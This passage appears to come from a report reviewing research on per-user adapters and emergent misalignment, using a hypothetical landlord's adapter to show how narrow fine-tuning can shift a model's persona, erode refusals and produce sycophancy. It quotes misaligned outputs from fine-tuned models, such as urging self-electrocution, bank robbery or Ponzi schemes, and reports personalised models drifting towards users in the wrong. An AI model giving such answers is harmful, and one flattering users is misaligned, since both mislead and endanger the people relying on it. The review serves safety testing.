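In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for the push in many more models. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned versions of seven base models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad medical advice, to give risky financial advice or to favour extreme sports. Another six had learned a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

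The procedure requires no knowledge of the training data. The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two models at each position. Effects that depend on the particular text should mostly average out, leaving those that are present whatever the text.

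They then used the model to translate this average difference into words. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the training. They also added an amplified copy of the difference back into the model. When they did this to the model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return.

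To check that they weren't overinterpreting the words, the researchers gave the activation results to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it what each model had learned. The agent could ask the models up to five questions, and it identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

A trace can be readable without affecting the output, so Minder and colleagues also tested its effect. They ran fine-tuned models while resetting the activations to the original model's values along this one direction. Predictions on the training documents got worse, as expected. For a Qwen and a Llama model, predictions on unrelated text got better, so the constant push had been making those predictions somewhat worse. The result for a Gemma model was unclear, because resetting almost any direction disrupted the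 model.

They explain the trace as a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so the model can reduce its error by representing that theme all the time. In line with this, the trace shrank when they mixed unrelated text into the training data, and broad training for general chat left little or no trace. An adapter trained only on the landlord's views about immigration resembles the narrow models, while one trained on a mixture of recipes, work emails and film ratings may leave a weaker trace.

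### How a small change travels

If the adapter adds its vector at layer 10 of a 32-layer model, each of the 22 later layers can enlarge the change, shrink it or turn it into something else.

Gröger and colleagues give a formula for the effect of small changes. Let h be the residual stream at layer 10, and let G be everything the model computes from there on. Adding a small vector v to h changes the result by about J(h)v, where J(h) is a matrix of slopes showing how sensitive G is to each direction near h. J(h) depends on h, which differs from prompt to prompt, so adding the same v can change one answer considerably and another hardly at all.

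The change also passes from earlier tokens to later ones through the keys and values in the KV cache. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 of these connections when Llama 3 70B predicts the token after position 101 (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), and each carries 128 numbers. If the landlord pastes in a ten-page lease, his adapter can slightly alter the stored keys and values for every token of it, and the model uses them all when it writes its answer.

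Finally, the change can alter which words are written. Suppose the base model is writing about notice periods and gives "must" a probability of 0.73 and "may" 0.27, and the adapter shifts these to 0.69 and 0.31. Software that always picks the most likely token writes "must" either way. Software that samples from these probabilities will write "may" about four more times in every hundred answers. The rest of the answer builds on that word, so even the base model would continue differently after "may" than after "must".

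Small chances add up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 1% chance of coming out differently, a 300-token answer would contain at least one difference about 95% of the time. Most of these differences would be harmless changes of wording, but some would matter, such as "may" instead of "must" in a legal answer.

### Switching the adapter off halfway

An adapter that is off while the model writes could still influence the answer if its effect travels through cached context. Gröger and colleagues tested this by running trained adapters either only while the model processed the prompt (the reading condition) or only afterwards, while it wrote the answer (the writing condition). The tests covered 18 models and six tasks and behaviours, including French answers, bullet points and school maths problems.

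| Adapter active | Share of the adapter's improvement kept |
|---|---|
| While reading the prompt only | 83% |
| While writing the answer only | 12% |

The reading phase includes the forward pass that produces the first word of the answer. An answer that opens in French is likely to continue in French, with or without an adapter. So the 83% combines the influence of the cached prompt with that of the first word, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

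One exception was tasks where the whole answer was a single label, for which either phase alone was usually enough. Another was the pirate persona on two base models without instruction training, which depended almost entirely on the writing phase. With the adapter active only during writing, these models kept 76% and 81% of the improvement. With it active only during reading, they began with a pirate's first word and then continued in their normal style.

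The experiment measured the behaviour that the adapters were meant to teach, so it can't show whether spillover spreads in the same way, but it does show that a provider can't remove an adapter's influence just by turning it off before the answer begins. A system that loads adapters only for suitable requests has to decide whether to load one before the model reads the prompt, or else recompute the cache without the adapter.

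### From a changed activation to a changed answer

The claim that an adapter alters every forward pass rests partly on algebra. The adapter leaves a pass unchanged only if, at every adapted matrix and every token, the input x lies in the null space of the adapter's update. For a trained adapter and real text, this practically never happens. But the algebra doesn't establish the size of the change, which could be in the tenth decimal place.

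Empirically, the change is sizeable and similar across subjects for most of the adapters that Gröger and colleagues trained. The Trafalgar comparison and the traces on web text suggest that this pattern extends to unrelated subjects when the training is narrow. The pattern is weaker for adapters that store a lot of arbitrary content. None of these studies measured it for adapters trained on real users' histories.

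Even a sizeable, constant push may not change an answer. Later layers can shrink it, and the most likely next word may have such a large lead that a small shift doesn't change it. Gröger and colleagues found that an adapter's effect on behaviour can fall faster than the strength of its push. In their tests, shift adapters kept at least 90% of their effect at 0.8 times the trained strength, but only about half at 0.61 times.

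They also trained the adapted matrices directly, without the limit on rank, and checked how well the models then predicted unrelated Wikipedia text. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the shared part made up more than 97% of what the update added, yet perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) stayed about the same. For Mistral-7B, perplexity roughly tripled. A model whose average perplexity is unchanged can still give an occasional bad answer, such as one that depends on a tenant's surname.

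Comparing the length of BAx with that of W0x on prompts about medicine, law and code takes a provider little compute. A ratio close to zero at every adapted matrix would be good evidence that the adapter has little effect on those prompts. If the ratio is larger, the provider has to compare the answers with the adapter loaded and unloaded, because the later layers may or may not turn the adapter's contribution into different words.

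## Testing whether an adapter has shifted the model's persona

An adapter trained on narrow data tends to shift the model's activations in roughly the same direction regardless of topic. A tester still has to check whether this shift also changes the model's persona.

Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, where the training data is much worse than an ordinary person's emails. The results show what an adapter can do to a persona, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

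### The eight-question test

The standard test starts with a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful dataset. Researchers ask it eight open-ended questions unrelated to that data and sample many answers to each. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude garbled text, at least 50 for coherence.

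Betley and colleagues introduced the test in the 2025 study that discovered emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the answers never mentioned the flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, report that the rate of harmful answers was about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

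These rates are hard to compare between studies. Betley and colleagues counted misaligned answers as a share of coherent answers only, while Drake and Eberstadt usually count them as a share of all answers. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on the Qwen coding model, they found 6.6% by the first method and 4.8% by the second. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rate also depends on the judge, the thresholds and the choice of questions. A model that has only become worse at answering can also look misaligned.

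Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, EMERGE, to deal with these problems. It has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each model, the team removes items on the subject of its training data and compares its scores with its scores before fine-tuning. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. Across eight open models, they found that two models with nearly the same rate on the eight questions could misbehave in very different ways.

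This matters for the landlord because his assistant could have a low overall rate and still discriminate against certain surnames. His provider would also need a control, such as a second adapter trained on the same prompts with neutral answers, to separate the effect of the landlord's contempt from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

### A toxic character inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside the model for the cause of emergent misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and GPT-4o wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any field made it misaligned on 44 unrelated test prompts, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. For example, after training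 on wrong car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

To find out what had changed, the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks each activation vector down into a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features. The search went as follows:

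1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on the test prompts, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning.
2. Take 1,000 leading candidates and add each one's direction to the original model's activations, to see which of them produce misaligned answers.
3. Adjust the strength of each so that no more than 10% of answers become incoherent, and keep the ten features with the strongest effect.
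4. Subtract these ten from the misaligned models, to see whether the harmful answers become rarer.

The team named the most powerful feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

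Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Bad advice is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce the training error by strengthening such a character. The model then shows the character's other habits on other subjects. If this is right, the landlord's adapter might strengthen whatever character the base model associates with writing like his.

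The toxic persona feature also became more active before the test detected misalignment. When the team mixed wrong answers with correct ones, the test detected misalignment once about 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad, but the feature was already noticeably more active at 5%. A provider could watch for a similar rise in each user's adapter, although it would first need a sparse autoencoder for its base model and a feature known to affect behaviour.

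### How easily the damage reverses

The same study found that the misalignment was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps on secure code, about 120 examples, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider range of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some kinds were not back to their original level after 180 steps.

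A provider might conclude that a short course of harmless examples would repair any adapter. There are two reasons for caution.

The speed of recovery may partly reflect the style of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32 on Qwen2.5-14B, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to undo the effect of the risky advice, and the model resisted a second round of it. The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the second round of risky advice took effect. They didn't repeat the OpenAI experiment, so we don't know whether length played a part there too.

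Rao and colleagues also checked for a warning sign that earlier researchers had found in the adapter's weights, a sudden change of direction during training. This change appeared in the first round of risky advice but not in later rounds, so the weights alone don't reliably show when behaviour changes.

The other reason is that the damage may be hidden rather than removed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models were trained on diluted harmful data, or fine-tuned on harmless data afterwards. These models no longer showed misalignment on general tests, but still showed it on prompts resembling the training context. A landlord's adapter repaired in either way might therefore pass the eight-question test and still misbehave when a question resembles his old writings.

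### Why a smaller adapter can do more harm

The OpenAI team fine-tuned whole models, while per-user adapters usually have a low rank. Drake and Eberstadt compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, using the same insecure code and prompt format. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning, which is about the rate for models trained on secure code. The difference held across four training runs of each kind.

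They then varied the rank:

| Rank of the LoRA adapter | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The second column of percentages is included because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which the test doesn't count as misaligned. Misalignment fell with rank by either measure. The rank-32 figure is higher than the 3.4% in the main comparison, so the individual numbers are less reliable than the trend.

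Drake and Eberstadt argue that a smaller adapter can shift the persona more than a larger one because a rank-1 adapter has too little capacity to learn a separate rule for writing insecure code. It is easier to strengthen a direction the model already has, associated with malicious characters, which also makes insecure code somewhat more likely. A higher-rank adapter, or full fine-tuning, can learn the narrow skill without strengthening that direction.

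The test measured how the training error changed when the activations moved slightly along the persona direction. Before fine-tuning, moving towards the persona reduced the error on insecure code (a slope of −0.52) more than on secure code (−0.37), while moving in a random direction made almost no difference. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was close to zero (−0.004), so moving towards the persona no longer helped with the task.

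Providers want to use low-rank adapters for individual users. But the result doesn't mean that raising the rank makes an adapter safe. It comes from one model family and one dataset, and the smaller Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

The training data also made a large difference. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. The rate was 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after reckless advice about extreme sports. They suggest that bad advice is already close to general misbehaviour in the model's representations, so learning the first produces the second even when the model isn't short of capacity. They didn't train a LoRA adapter on the medical data.

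Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on bad advice using rank 32. On 168 unrelated prompts, 26.8% of the answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice, even though they required a coherence score of at least 70. Using a small base model therefore doesn't protect against the effects of this kind of data. The landlord's writings are openly hostile prose, so they are probably more like bad advice than insecure code.

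### Moving the persona direction and removing it

Drake and Eberstadt calculated their persona direction by averaging the residual stream over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned ones. This direction might correlate with misalignment without causing it, so they tried two interventions.

The transplant experiment added the direction from one model to the activations of another that shared its original pretraining but not its fine-tuning. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. That is fewer than two extra harmful answers in a hundred, but they were spread over all eight questions. The 2.83% is an average over three training runs. A fourth run produced too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction.

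The ablation removed the part of the activations that lay along the persona direction. It was run on the fully fine-tuned medical model because that model misbehaved often enough for a reduction to be visible. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. The persona direction is thus one cause of the misbehaviour but accounts for only about half of it. Removing the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the model somewhat less coherent.

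Removing the direction found with insecure code did not reduce the medical model's misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions for all four datasets and found a cosine similarity of 0.27 between code and medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other five pairs. Directions from repeated runs on insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. These figures are corrected for the large component that all activations share. Without the correction, the financial and sports directions had a similarity of 0.57 instead of 0.04. Each dataset seems to bring out a largely different bad persona.

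The parts of the model that produce the behaviour may overlap more. Each attention layer contains several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Haseeb and Tahir ranked the heads in their three adapted models by how far each one moved the activations towards misalignment, and the same three heads were in the top five for every model. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's output. On nine prompts, the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing randomly chosen heads had much less effect. However, all three datasets consist of bad advice in the same format, so these results can't show whether training on a different kind of data would affect the same heads.

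Drake and Eberstadt describe their work as a case study of one model family, and several results rest on a single training run. They also tried to prevent the effect during training, but how well this worked depended on the data.

### The distance account

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmful data generalises like any other training, so it most affects prompts that the base model represents similarly to the training data. The paper rejects the idea that the model takes on an evil persona.

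They took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They recorded the base model's activation at a middle layer for each of these prompts and for each training prompt, then averaged the training activations. A prompt's distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activation and that average. Then they fine-tuned the models, and a judge scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100.

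Harm fell as distance rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 means harm always falls as distance rises and 0 means no trend. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation for the same models was −0.07. The distance depends only on the base model and the training data, so a tester can calculate it before training an adapter.

The correlation looks stronger than it would for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20. They also reported the layer that gave the best result for each model, though many other layers showed the same trend. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6. In the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness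 can't explain the result for insecure code, where they found no strong link between it and distance from the training data.

Three further experiments support their case. In the first, they kept the content of the training data but changed its format. For example, a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation became a request to write a function that checks a donor's eligibility, with the same bad advice in the code. This change cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the model were learning a bad character only from the harmful content, the format should matter less.

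In the second, they compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data. On the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A provider that removed the same "evil direction" from every user's adapter could make some of them more misaligned.

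In the third, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. They used all 2,000 prompts and four models trained on insecure code. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a general change of persona.

This is the weakest of the three experiments, because the average correlation of −0.08 combines very different results. The correlation for the prompted models was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. The fine-tuned Olmo model had almost the same correlation as the prompted one, at −0.65. So on Olmo, one of the four models, an explicitly prompted persona produced the pattern that is supposed to rule out a persona.

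The distance account has also barely been tested on adapters, if at all. Li and colleagues list all 12 models as fully fine-tuned, although one followed the original study's recipe, which Drake and Eberstadt describe as LoRA. If low-rank adapters do rely on a general persona as a shortcut, harm might fall more slowly with distance in adapted models than in the models Li and colleagues studied.

### How consistent the persona is

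If fine-tuning gave the model a stable bad character, that character should show in what the model writes about itself as well as in its advice. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, using Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA adapters trained on six harmful datasets. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI system and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

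The models trained on bad financial, sports or medical advice picked the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice picked the aligned description every time. But with ten attempts at each of 350 questions, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65% (insecure code), 97% (security advice) and 92% (legal advice) of the questions.

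The two groups also differed when asked to pick out their own answers. The model trained on financial advice chose its own very harmful answers over an alternative 99% of the time. The insecure-code model chose only 14% of its most harmful answers, but 97% of its harmless ones. A tester therefore can't rely on the landlord's assistant to report whether it has become prejudiced. One answer per question isn't enough either, since every model in the study looked more harmful over ten attempts than over one.

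Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a model can still play different characters after fine-tuning. They had four model families answer a questionnaire about moral judgements in the role of 100 different people, repeating each question ten times. Answers became more extreme after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A score for how consistently each character answered across repetitions fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code.

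A loss of general ability doesn't seem to be the reason, because the models did about as well as before on a test of factual knowledge. The landlord could notice this kind of change when he asks the assistant to consider a dispute from his tenant's point of view and gets a caricature. The large drop with secure code is another reason to include a control adapter, since harmless fine-tuning can make a model's characters less stable too.

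### What the two accounts predict for the landlord

On the persona account, training on the landlord's contempt strengthens a contemptuous character, which can appear wherever the assistant has some freedom in its answer. The advice about the rash might be dismissive, and the letter about the notice period might be needlessly harsh. If so, a tester should find some harm even on prompts very different from anything the landlord wrote, and a persona feature should be more active when the adapter is loaded.

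If the distance account is right, most of the harm should appear on questions close to his own writing. A question about an immigrant tenant's complaint would be at high risk. The question about the rash would be at risk only if the base model represented it similarly to his opinions.

The two accounts agree more than their titles suggest. In both, narrow training can cause harmful responses to unrelated prompts, and the kind of data makes a large difference. Both sets of experiments found that removing a model's own misalignment direction reduces the harm, but removing a direction taken from another dataset doesn't. Neither account fits the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single evil persona, the same for every dataset and prompt, and the differences Weckauff and colleagues found between datasets are further evidence against it.

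A more modest persona account is still plausible, because adding or removing persona features changes how often models misbehave, which distance from the training data doesn't explain by itself. Li and colleagues have the better evidence on where the harm appears. The two accounts can be combined if fine-tuning strengthens a persona feature that is more active on prompts resembling the training data. Someone could test this by measuring such a feature on prompts at increasing distances from that data.

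Premise 3 of the argument about separate weights, that narrow training can move general traits, doesn't depend on which account is correct. If harm fades with distance, the landlord's more remote questions are safer, but they may still get harmful answers. On the 2,000 unfiltered prompts, mostly ordinary chatbot requests, the four models trained on insecure code still had an average harm score of 27.7 out of 100.

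### Choosing test prompts at several distances

Eight fixed questions can't separate the two accounts, and they can easily miss harm concentrated near the training data. Suppose the landlord's adapter gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts close to his writings and 0.5% of distant ones. A tester who samples 100 answers to distant prompts has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful answers. With 100 answers to close prompts, that chance is less than 1 in 30,000.

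Testers can also make the opposite mistake of using only prompts about immigration. They will then mostly measure what the adapter was meant to do, and will learn little about unintended changes to the model's persona.

A provider can run a better test with what it already has. It can run the landlord's training text through the base model, average the activations and measure how far several thousand candidate prompts are from that average. It can then sort the prompts into bands by distance and sample answers from each band with the landlord's adapter loaded, with the control adapter loaded and with neither. A similar harm rate in every band would suggest a general change of persona, while a rate that falls with distance would support the distance account and show roughly how far the spillover reaches.

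The tester should calculate the distances instead of judging them by subject. Li and colleagues found that medical, financial and sports advice were close together, while insecure code was far from all three. The question about the rash may therefore be closer to the landlord's opinions than the script for sorting rental applications is, because the question and the opinions are both conversational prose. The script needs its own test whatever its distance, because it could affect every applicant.

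Each prompt should also appear in several wordings. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged. The average harm score for the same question could vary by 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the tokens. Distance barely predicted these changes, so a single safe answer to the question about the rash is weak evidence that the model will answer safely when the landlord words it slightly differently.

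## Measuring spillover from ordinary personal data

Most experiments on spillover use deliberately harmful training data. A real user's adapter would learn from messages, tastes and opinions, and researchers know much less about how far the effects of such data spread.

The literature on personalisation doesn't fill this gap. In *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of the field, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning on a user's data may weaken a model's safety training even when the data is benign, but the 2023 study they cite for this is about fine-tuning in general. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) states, as a requirement rather than a test result, that a deployed system must keep to its safety constraints whatever the user's profile suggests.

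A limited search found no study that trained per-user adapters on objectionable values and then tested them on unrelated prompts, though one may exist. For now, anyone judging the landlord's case has to rely on evidence from situations that only partly resemble it.

### Adapters trained on what one person has read

The closest evidence is in *From Retrieval to Weights* by Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026). They collected Google search histories from 515 people and downloaded the pages those people had visited. They then trained a separate adapter for each of 150 participants on the text of that person's pages. The base model was the very small Qwen3-0.6B, and the adapters used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight into a magnitude and a direction.

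Loading a person's own adapter improved the model's predictions of that person's remaining pages by 0.380 nats per token. The team also tested each adapter on pages from 20 other participants, where the improvement was 0.107 nats smaller. So about 0.27 of the 0.38 nats, or roughly 70% of the improvement, was not specific to the individual. It presumably came from what all the collections had in common, such as being German web text.

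Without the other participants' pages, the whole improvement would have looked specific to each person. A test for spillover can go wrong in the same way, because a change seen with the landlord's adapter might appear with anyone's.

The participants had also answered 36 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. The adapters raised the model's share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points, but they didn't make the model answer more like the participants. When a participant had got a question wrong, their adapter lowered the probability of the option they had chosen.

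If an adapter is meant to capture only one person, better general knowledge is spillover too. A less welcome side effect was that the adapted models scored no better than chance when Wigbels and colleagues read their answers as letters from A to D, so they compared the probabilities of the options' wording instead. They expected the low scores, because training on a narrow body of running text, with no general data mixed in, can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. A model with an adapter trained on the landlord's raw messages might therefore follow instructions less well on every subject.

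This case still only loosely resembles the landlord's, because these people had read the pages rather than written them, and the study didn't test safety or values.

### Training on unpopular tastes

For opinions, the closest experiments involve taste. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes two that trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One experiment used 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular preferences in art, music, colour and architecture. Li and colleagues give a similar example, a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The other experiment used 200 correct, harmless answers that mentioned things like manure or stool samples.

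Each model answered the eight standard misalignment questions 150 times, which makes 1,200 answers.

| Training data | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers | Misaligned, share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | 918 | 54 | 5.88% |
| Answers mentioning excrement | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% |

The paper compares these rates with the 4.01% that an earlier study found after training on insecure code. On this evidence, training on a person's odd but innocent preferences could do about as much damage as training on deliberately bad data.

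That reading is doubtful, partly because the comparison is with other studies' models rather than the same model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much the training added. The rate also depends heavily on the judge. For the same answers about taste and the same scoring rule, it was 3.72% with GPT-4o mini and 8.02% with GPT-5 mini.

The taste model also gave 282 answers that failed the coherence test, nearly a quarter of the total. Fine-tuning may simply have damaged the model. *Position* acknowledges that the results can't distinguish weakened safety training from lost ability or a change of persona.

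Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found some evidence for the damage explanation. Training on natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A provider that finds harmful answers from an ordinary user's adapter should therefore check whether the adapter has made the model's answers worse in general.

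The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on unpopular tastes and compared the resulting misalignment direction with that of a model trained on bad medical advice. The cosine similarity was 0.80. When they rewrote the same tastes as short computer functions, it fell to −0.12. The component that all activations share may account for part of the 0.80. But the tastes were the same in both formats, so their content alone can't explain the resemblance between the two directions.

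### Losing refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning on benign data can also make a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the training examples most responsible for this change. They worked with Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

Their method has three steps:

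1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on preferences for safe ones. The resulting changes in the weights give a danger direction and a safety direction.
2. For each benign example, calculate how a single training step on it would change each adapted weight matrix.
3. Take the cosine similarity between that change and the danger direction, subtract its similarity to the safety direction, and add up the results over all the matrices.

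A high score means that the example pushes the weights towards the harmful model, even if nothing in its text looks harmful. The team ranked the examples, took five groups of 1,000 from across the ranking, and trained a separate rank-8 adapter on each group. They then measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. These are the results for Dolly, with the more effective of their two danger directions:

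| Model | Unsafe answers, highest-risk group | Unsafe answers, lowest-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.27% | 2.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.82% | 4.73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.27% | 0.36% |

Two users with equally innocent histories of the same length could therefore end up with very different adapters, and an average over many users would hide the difference. However, Wang and colleagues chose a higher learning rate for this test to produce larger losses, so the figures reflect fairly aggressive training.

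Screening the text for harmful content wouldn't reliably solve the problem. When the team ranked the examples with a model that rates text safety, unsafe answers fell steadily from the highest-risk to the lowest-risk group in only 1 of 6 cases, compared with 10 of 12 for the new score. Scores calculated on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked for the 32-billion one, where the rate of unsafe answers fell from 28.91% in the highest-risk group to 2.00% in the lowest. A provider could therefore score a user's data on a small model before training an adapter for a larger one.

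Safety can also decline late in training. The team tracked Qwen3-8B's safety score during training on 5,000 Dolly examples. The score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights moved quickly in the danger direction, then dropped below 1 after the movement had slowed. If the provider keeps adding to a user's adapter, a test after the first few updates could miss a similar drop.

No one in this study scored a person's own messages, so it is unknown how much of an ordinary history would fall into the high-risk group.

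### Personalisation without changed weights

Personalisation itself might also cause the harm, even when no weights change. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), using a framework called PRISK. They gave 13 models information about a user in the prompt, without changing the weights.

The information came in two forms. A profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. A memory contained invented past conversations on related subjects, none of which answered the question. The team compared answers with neither, with one of the two, and with both, using three measures:

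- *Irrelevant personalisation.* The questions have answers that don't depend on who is asking. A judge model checks for needless references to the user, and 100 means there are none.
- *Preference narrowing.* The user asks for open-ended advice. The score is the percentage of options useful to that user that the answer includes.
- *Sycophantic bias.* The model either hears from a user who is clearly in the wrong or has to stay neutral on something the user has a preference about. A score of 100 means that the answer doesn't drift towards the user's side.

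Averaging the results for the 13 models gives the following scores:

| Measure (higher is better) | No user information | Profile only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalisation | 100.0 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Preference narrowing | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Sycophantic bias | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The paper reports average drops of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These match the differences between "no user information" and "both", apart from rounding, so they are percentage points rather than percentages of the starting score. Most of the drop came from the profile.

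Some drop in the irrelevant personalisation score is to be expected, because a model with no information about the user has nothing irrelevant to mention and is bound to score close to 100. Wang and colleagues also worded questions to invite personalisation, and they describe the framework as a stress test. Scores varied widely between models. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 on irrelevant personalisation and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

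The other two results are more worrying because they concern the substance of the advice. When told to consider first whether the user's information was needed, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 15.6 to 91.0 on irrelevant personalisation, but its score for useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9. The model stopped mentioning the user but still left out most of the useful options. A profile lowered accuracy on factual and mathematical questions by at most 4.3%, so a provider that tested only for correct answers would miss most of these effects.

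Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, similarly found that the safety of a model's answers to dangerous prompts and its performance on ordinary tasks both varied with the user identity it was personalised to.

If the landlord's assistant starts agreeing with him in disputes where he is wrong, the adapter may therefore not be the cause. A short description of him in the prompt might have had the same effect. The provider needs to know whether it would, because if so, replacing the adapter with a prompt wouldn't help.

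### The same values in a prompt and in an adapter

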